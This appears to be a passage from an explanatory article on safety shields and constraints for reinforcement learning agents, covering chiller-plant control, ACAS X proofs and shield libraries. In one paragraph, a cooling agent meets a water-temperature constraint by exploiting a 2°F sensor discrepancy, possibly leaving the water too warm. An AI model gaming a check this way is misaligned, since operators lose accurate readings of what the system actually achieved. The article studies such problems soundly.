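Most of these remedies make a rule guard against more possibilities, and a rule that guards against too many leaves no useful action. Suppose whoever wrote the water-tank rule doesn't know the pump and allows for an inflow of 20 liters a second. Three seconds could add 60 liters, so the valve may open only at 39 liters or below. The tank is safe but often less than half full. If the rule allows for 33 liters a second, three seconds could add 99 liters, and the valve may never open. The tank then eventually runs dry, so the specification is no longer realizable, even though the real pump never delivers more than 2 liters a second.

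The obvious remedy is to measure the unknown value instead of guessing it, as the adaptive shields of Feng and colleagues do for the slope of a track. Not knowing the true values can greatly reduce reward. In the gravity world, the agent earned an average reward of 8.3 with estimated probabilities and was unsafe in 4 percent of episodes. With the true probabilities, it earned 19.9 and was unsafe in 4.5 percent.

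How far ahead the shield looks matters as well. Brorholt and colleagues varied this in the gravity world, using estimated probabilities throughout.

| Steps considered | Average reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24.6 | 47.1% |
| 50 | 19.4 | 13.2% |
| 100 | 8.3 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 1.2 | 1.5% |

A shorter lookahead restricts the agent less, but the shield can miss dangers. In the crossroads world, with a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, the agent was unsafe in 40 percent of episodes, the same as with no shield.

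A designer can also interpret uncertain estimates optimistically. If the probability of an accident is between 10 and 30 percent and the limit is 20 percent, a cautious shield blocks the action and an optimistic one allows it. The optimistic shield lets the agent gather data that would show whether the risk is below the limit, but the agent may have accidents in the process. Brorholt and colleagues suggest starting with an optimistic shield and tightening it later. This approach might suit a cheap robot that can survive a few falls, but not a car driving near pedestrians.

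Where violations are undesirable but not critical, a shield can guide agents early in training and then be removed. Carr and colleagues trained agents with a shield for 1,000 episodes. When they then switched it off suddenly, the agents committed 1,867 violations during the 5,000 training episodes and 502 afterward. When they instead gradually lowered the probability of applying the shield, the agents committed 27 violations during training and 5 afterward. The agents had learned most of the rule by then, but without the shield they no longer had a guarantee.

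## Use on real equipment and the labour of writing constraints

All the experiments described so far ran in simulation. Könighofer and colleagues write that researchers have only recently applied shields to robotics and autonomous driving, and call this work "the first steps" toward real-world use. Their robotics example is a controller for a flexible robot arm. Two projects in other fields, building cooling and aircraft collision avoidance, give more detail on who wrote the constraints and how much work it took.

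### A learning agent in charge of two cooling plants

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that ran the chiller plants of a university campus and of a building with shops, apartments and a clinic. A chiller plant cools the water that a building uses to cool its air. The researchers came from DeepMind, Google and Trane, a building controls supplier. Every five minutes, the agent read 50 measurements and chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps to run. Its reward was higher when the plant used less energy.

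The researchers wrote the constraints with Trane and the facility managers. Of these, 59 restricted the agent's actions and 24 restricted later sensor readings. An action constraint might cap a chiller's temperature setting at 42°F (about 6°C). The program could check action constraints before acting, so the agent never recommended an action that broke one.

A constraint on readings might say that the water must stay at or below 45°F for the next 15 minutes. Nobody could guarantee this, because the weather and the building's occupants also affect the temperature. Ten neural networks therefore predicted the highest reading that would follow each action. The program kept an action only if

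μ + σ ≤ u,

where μ is the average of the ten predictions, σ is their standard deviation and u is the limit. If the average is 44.2°F and σ is 0.5, the action passes. If the networks disagree more and σ is 1, the program discards it. From up to 100,000 candidate actions, the agent usually picked the remaining one with the lowest predicted energy use, with a similar allowance for uncertainty. In 5 percent of its decisions, it tried a promising action that it knew less about.

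These were engineering limits without a proof. The researchers did not derive them from a formal specification, and the environment model was a set of trained networks that could be wrong. They accepted small violations of the constraints on readings. They considered penalties instead, but found it very hard to get specific values from the people who knew the plant.

The agent had several other safeguards. The building's control system checked each action and could change it. The old rule-based controller took over if the agent broke a constraint by more than a tolerated amount or found no allowed action. Either company could also turn the agent off, and it stayed off until an operator flipped a switch.

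The agent and the old controller ran each plant on alternate days for three months. Luo and colleagues discarded the first two hours after each switch and compared hours with similar weather and demand. The agent used about 9 percent less energy on the campus and 13 percent less in the other building. In the one trial for which they plot compliance, the agent satisfied the constraints on readings most of the time, about as often as the old controller.

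The trials took place between the hottest and coldest parts of the year, and the savings were smaller when the weather was warm and demand was high. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes them as two live field experiments, which are weaker evidence than a broad, lasting rollout. The trials also don't show how much extra energy the constraints caused the system to use, because the researchers never ran the agent with fewer constraints.

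### Constraints that left no allowed action

The facility managers could easily judge whether a situation was acceptable, but they had never had to write down every limit as an inequality. Some of the resulting constraints conflicted. Suppose one constraint requires a water setting of at most 44°F and another limits each change to 2°F. If the current setting is 48°F, no new setting satisfies both.

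Luo and colleagues discovered conflicts between constraints when the live program produced no actions. They then identified the constraints responsible and asked Trane which ones were necessary. A solver like the one Kim and colleagues used for their robot could probably have found many of the conflicts among action constraints before the trial.

The researchers also compared the agent's decisions with those of the old controller. Several times, the old controller had taken an action that the constraints forbade, so the researchers relaxed those constraints. This comparison can reveal constraints that are too strict, but not ones that are missing. Relaxing a constraint on this basis is justified only if the old controller's action was safe.

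To limit wear, a chiller could not switch on or off more than once every two hours, a constraint similar to the three-second lock on the water tank's valve. Before switching one off, the agent would have needed to predict whether the others could meet demand for two hours, but its networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. The researchers therefore removed this decision from the learned model and used expert knowledge and past data to write separate rules for the number of chillers.

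Sensor drift complicated the constraints further. In one case, the sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe. The agent learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which produced a reading of 45°F on the main pipe and satisfied the constraint. If the sensor on the main pipe was the faulty one, the water was actually 2°F too warm.

### Checking an aircraft collision-avoidance system

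The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X, which advises pilots to climb or descend, or not to, when another aircraft comes too close. It is meant to prevent near misses, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet (152 meters) of each other horizontally and 100 feet (30 meters) vertically. Its designers optimized its advice in advance, so it does not learn in flight.

The designers of ACAS X modeled encounters between aircraft as a Markov decision process and computed a table of scores for each possible piece of advice (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021, *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*). A near miss has a large negative value and giving advice has a small negative value, so the system gives no advice unless the danger is great enough. In flight, it estimates scores that fall between the table's entries and picks the advice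 with the best score, while also applying some rules of thumb.

The table has more than 29 million regions between its entries, too many to verify directly. For each kind of advice, researchers instead worked out a formula for the safe region, the positions and speeds from which following the advice prevents a near miss.

Suppose an aircraft in level flight meets another head-on at the same height, and ACAS X advises a climb of at least 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. The model assumes that the pilot accelerates upward at no less than a quarter of gravity, about 8 feet per second squared. If the climb rate starts at v₀ and rises to v₁ at acceleration a, the height gained after t seconds is

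v₁t − (v₁ − v₀)²/(2a),

once the aircraft has reached v₁. Here the gain is 25t − 39 feet, which passes 100 feet after about 5.6 seconds. If the aircraft are closing at 800 feet per second, they must be about 4,950 feet apart when the pilot starts to respond, so that at least 500 feet remain at that moment. A five-second delay before the pilot responds adds another 4,000 feet.

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, proved that such regions are safe. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) gives the theorem in a form much like that of the train proof:

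(Init ∧ L) → [(((advice; ?L) ∪ skip); acceleration; motion)*] no collision.

In each round, the system either gives new advice that passes the test for the safe region L or keeps its current advice. The pilot then chooses an acceleration, and the aircraft continue flying. People wrote the specification, the motion model and the safe region.

Jeannin and colleagues used the proved region to examine the then-current version of ACAS X, not to filter advice in flight. They found cases in which the system's advice conflicted with their theorem. A conflict is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't always mean that the advice is dangerous. The simplest region assumes that the pilot receives no further instructions, so it can reject advice that a later correction would make safe. The 2016 version of the work, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, also covers follow-up advice.

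These proofs assume that the other aircraft flies in a straight line at constant speed. Cleaveland and colleagues let the other aircraft maneuver by treating the encounter as a game between two pilots. They still limit its vertical acceleration, because no strategy guarantees escape from an aircraft that is strictly more maneuverable. Their theorem shows that the pilot always has at least one safe maneuver, while the earlier theorem covers every response that follows the advice.

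### Hundreds of hours for one proof

Kheterpal, Tang and Jeannin (2022), in *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners*, estimate that the ACAS X proof took "on the order of hundreds of hours" of human interaction, and they give the same figure for a proof about drones that turn to avoid a collision. Jeannin was the first author of the ACAS X proof, so the ACAS X estimate is first-hand.

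Some of this time went into turning the definition of safety into a test that a computer can run quickly. The definition requires the other aircraft to stay outside a rectangle around the pilot's own aircraft at every moment. An encounter has infinitely many moments, so the test needs an equivalent formula that doesn't require checking each one.

Kheterpal and colleagues wrote software that finds this formula from the geometry. As a rectangle moves along a curve, most of the area it sweeps lies between the paths of two opposite corners, so an obstacle above one path and below the other is at risk of being hit. When the direction of travel changes enough, a different pair of corners bounds the swept area, and part of the rectangle can stick out beyond the corner paths. The software also checks the whole rectangle at each point where the pair changes, because otherwise it would classify some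 collisions as safe.

For ACAS X, the software found a general formula in 0.57 seconds. A standard algebraic method took 1.1 seconds, so this example alone is weak evidence that the new method was needed. The turning drone is stronger evidence, because the new method took 45 seconds and the standard one had not finished after eight hours.

The software handles only polygons that move in a plane without rotating, and it does not yet produce a proof that a theorem prover can check. The estimate of hundreds of hours is for the whole ACAS X proof, so the time the software saves is unknown.

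Experts can also save work by reusing a proof when they change a model, instead of proving the whole system safe again. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* uses ACAS X as an example. The original theorem used the slow definition of the safe region, and its safety result carries over easily to the version with the fast formula.

### Why modeling keeps shields out of common use

Hundreds of hours may be reasonable for a system intended for all large aircraft, but they are hard to justify for a single building. Luo and colleagues chose reinforcement learning partly because it doesn't need a detailed physical model of each building. They note that such models take a lot of work to create, and that the owner of an older building may not think the work worthwhile.

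Pranger and Könighofer argue that similar labour has kept shielding out of common use, even though researchers have studied the theory well. Users of their earlier program, Tempest, had to read its output tables and connect them to a learning program themselves. They also had to write a model of the environment in PRISM, a specialized language that few reinforcement learning researchers know, and decide which details they could leave out without losing the guarantee. Pranger and Könighofer build these tools and did not survey potential users, but the experience with the cooling plants supports their view.

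Their new Python library, tempestpy, removes most of the first barrier. The user supplies a PRISM model, a safety property and a risk limit. For each action a in each state s, the library computes

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · m(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. P is the probability of reaching s′, and m(s′) is the lowest probability of a later violation that any policy can achieve from there. Suppose moving east takes the agent to safe ground with probability 0.9 and to a slippery tile with probability 0.1. If even the best policy falls into lava 20 percent of the time from that tile, the risk of moving east is 0.02. A limit of 0.05 allows the move, and a limit of 0.01 blocks it.

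The library does this calculation once before training and stores the results, so a user can try another limit without repeating it. During training, a few lines of code use the stored risks to mask or replace unsafe actions.

The software also generates the model for grids in MiniGridSafe. A grid's definition already lists its walls, lava, slippery tiles and moving characters, and the software translates these into readable PRISM rules. For example, the rule for moving north from a slippery tile lists each tile where the agent may land and the probability of landing there.

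This works because the grid's definition completely describes its world. A chiller plant has no such description, so an engineer using tempestpy there would still have to write the model and the function that translates sensor readings into the model's states. The library also lists every state separately, which limits it to small models. Pranger and Könighofer plan to add a more compact representation and automatic translation for other simulators, including one for robotics.

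### Leaving part of the rule to the learner

Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024), in *Safety Through Permissibility*, try to reduce the work of writing constraints by asking the designer for only part of the rule. They call an action non-permissible if it can't lead to the best possible return. The designer lists some unsafe or non-permissible actions but doesn't have to supply an environment model. A post-shield blocks the listed actions, and the agent learns from rewards to avoid the other unsafe or non-permissible ones.

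For example, the rule for a simulated car forbids steering further toward the edge of the road once the car is more than halfway from the center to the edge. If the agent tries to, the shield turns the wheel by the same amount in the opposite direction.

The approach requires every unsafe action to end the episode with the lowest possible reward, so the best policy can never include one. The agent can therefore learn to avoid hazards that the designer did not list. However, it learns about those hazards by taking unsafe actions, which is acceptable in a simulator but could be disastrous on a road.

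The shielded agents learned quickly in all three tests. In CartPole, which involves balancing a pole on a cart, the shielded agent reached the best result in 200 episodes, while an unshielded agent had not done so after 500. In the driving test, the car learned to stay on the road in 40 episodes. In Flappy Bird, the shielded agent needed 1,550 episodes instead of 1,750, which saved more than 20 hours of computing.

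The agents also did better than agents with two other kinds of shield, one computed in advance and one that simulates future actions. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing the rule by hand. With the computed shield, the agent learned as if the machine had carried out the blocked action, which Politowicz and colleagues say harmed its learning. The computed shield was also at a disadvantage in CartPole because their safety definition covered only the pole's angle, although the episode also ends if the cart moves too far.

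Politowicz and colleagues claim that their shields are correct and interfere as little as possible. The shields are correct only if the list of unsafe actions is complete, and Politowicz and colleagues deliberately leave it incomplete. Blocking safe actions because they earn too little reward also goes beyond minimal interference as Alshiekh and colleagues define it. Politowicz and colleagues acknowledge that their shield can't prevent a failure that an earlier action has already made inevitable. For example, a car that crosses the halfway line at high speed and a steep angle may leave the road however it steers.

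An error in the published CartPole rule shows how easily mistakes enter such lists. The text forbids pushing the cart in the direction opposite to the pole's fall. Under CartPole's standard equations, however, the printed formula forbids pushing it in the same direction as the fall, which would help to catch the pole. The agent's good results suggest that this is only a misprint. But the method includes no proof or exhaustive check that would have caught the mistake if a designer had copied the formula into a program.

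### Written, computed and partly learned rules compared

Feng and colleagues want an expert to write the rule and prove it. They aim to use "a minimal yet crucial amount of human insight" and to finish the safety analysis before the machine runs. They object that computed tables scale poorly, especially if a program must compute one for every model that might be true. Methods that analyze actions while the machine runs can adapt more easily, but most look only a limited time ahead.

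Their software can reduce the proof work. If the unknown quantities are plain numbers and the equations of motion have polynomial solutions, an algorithm can in principle settle every statement the expert has to prove. In practice it may be too slow, because its running time can grow doubly exponentially with the number of variables. More complicated models may need manual proofs.

Könighofer and colleagues want a program to compute the rule from a specification and a model, so nobody has to find an invariant. They acknowledge that real applications may need far larger models than current methods can handle, and they list obtaining a reliable model as an open problem. Politowicz and colleagues address this problem by doing without a model, but their guarantee is much weaker.

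| | Written and proved | Computed from a model | Partly left to the learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | One formula can cover infinitely many states, but a new kind of machine needs new proof work | Current methods handle up to billions of states; tempestpy handles only small models | The rule can be short in a large world, but covers only the cases its author lists |
| Errors that can go unnoticed | Wrong specification or model | Wrong specification, model or translation of sensor readings | Wrong or missing entries in the list, and hazards the agent hasn't learned |
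| Readability | Short guards; following the proof takes a specialist | Large tables, unless software condenses them | A few short conditions |
| Guarantee | Covers every future step within the model | Covers every future step or a fixed number, with no risk or a limited risk | Covers only the listed actions, one step at a time |

There is a strong case for writing and proving the rule when a few equations describe the machine's motion, as with a train, because one proof can cover many trains and the guard stays short. Computing the rule makes more sense for a small world with many irregular obstacles, where a person would struggle to find an inequality that fits. A partial list is useful mainly in simulators and other settings where an accident does little harm.

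The amount of labour is harder to compare. The estimate for the ACAS X proof covers an unusually difficult problem. Politowicz and colleagues say that writing their rules takes little time, but they did not measure the time or compare it with that needed for a model. Luo and colleagues describe adjusting their constraints as time-consuming, although they had no proof to write. Much of the work in that project was finding out what the facility managers wanted, and anyone who writes a formal specification has to do the same.

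### Proofs written by language models

Language models may greatly reduce the work of writing the proofs. They have already produced machine-checked proofs, some of them about software. Such proofs take human experts a long time. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years.

A proof about a train or an aircraft depends on a description of how the physical machine moves, whereas a proof about software alone concerns program code, which a computer can examine directly.

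Even so, a language model could take over much of the proof work for such machines. An expert wouldn't have to trust the model's reasoning, because a theorem prover such as KeYmaera X checks every step. A language model could also draft the guard, and the prover would reject any proof of a guard that is unsafe in the environment model. But the prover can't check the specification or the environment model against the real world, so someone who knows the equipment would still have to review both, as Trane and the facility managers reviewed the constraints for the chiller plants.
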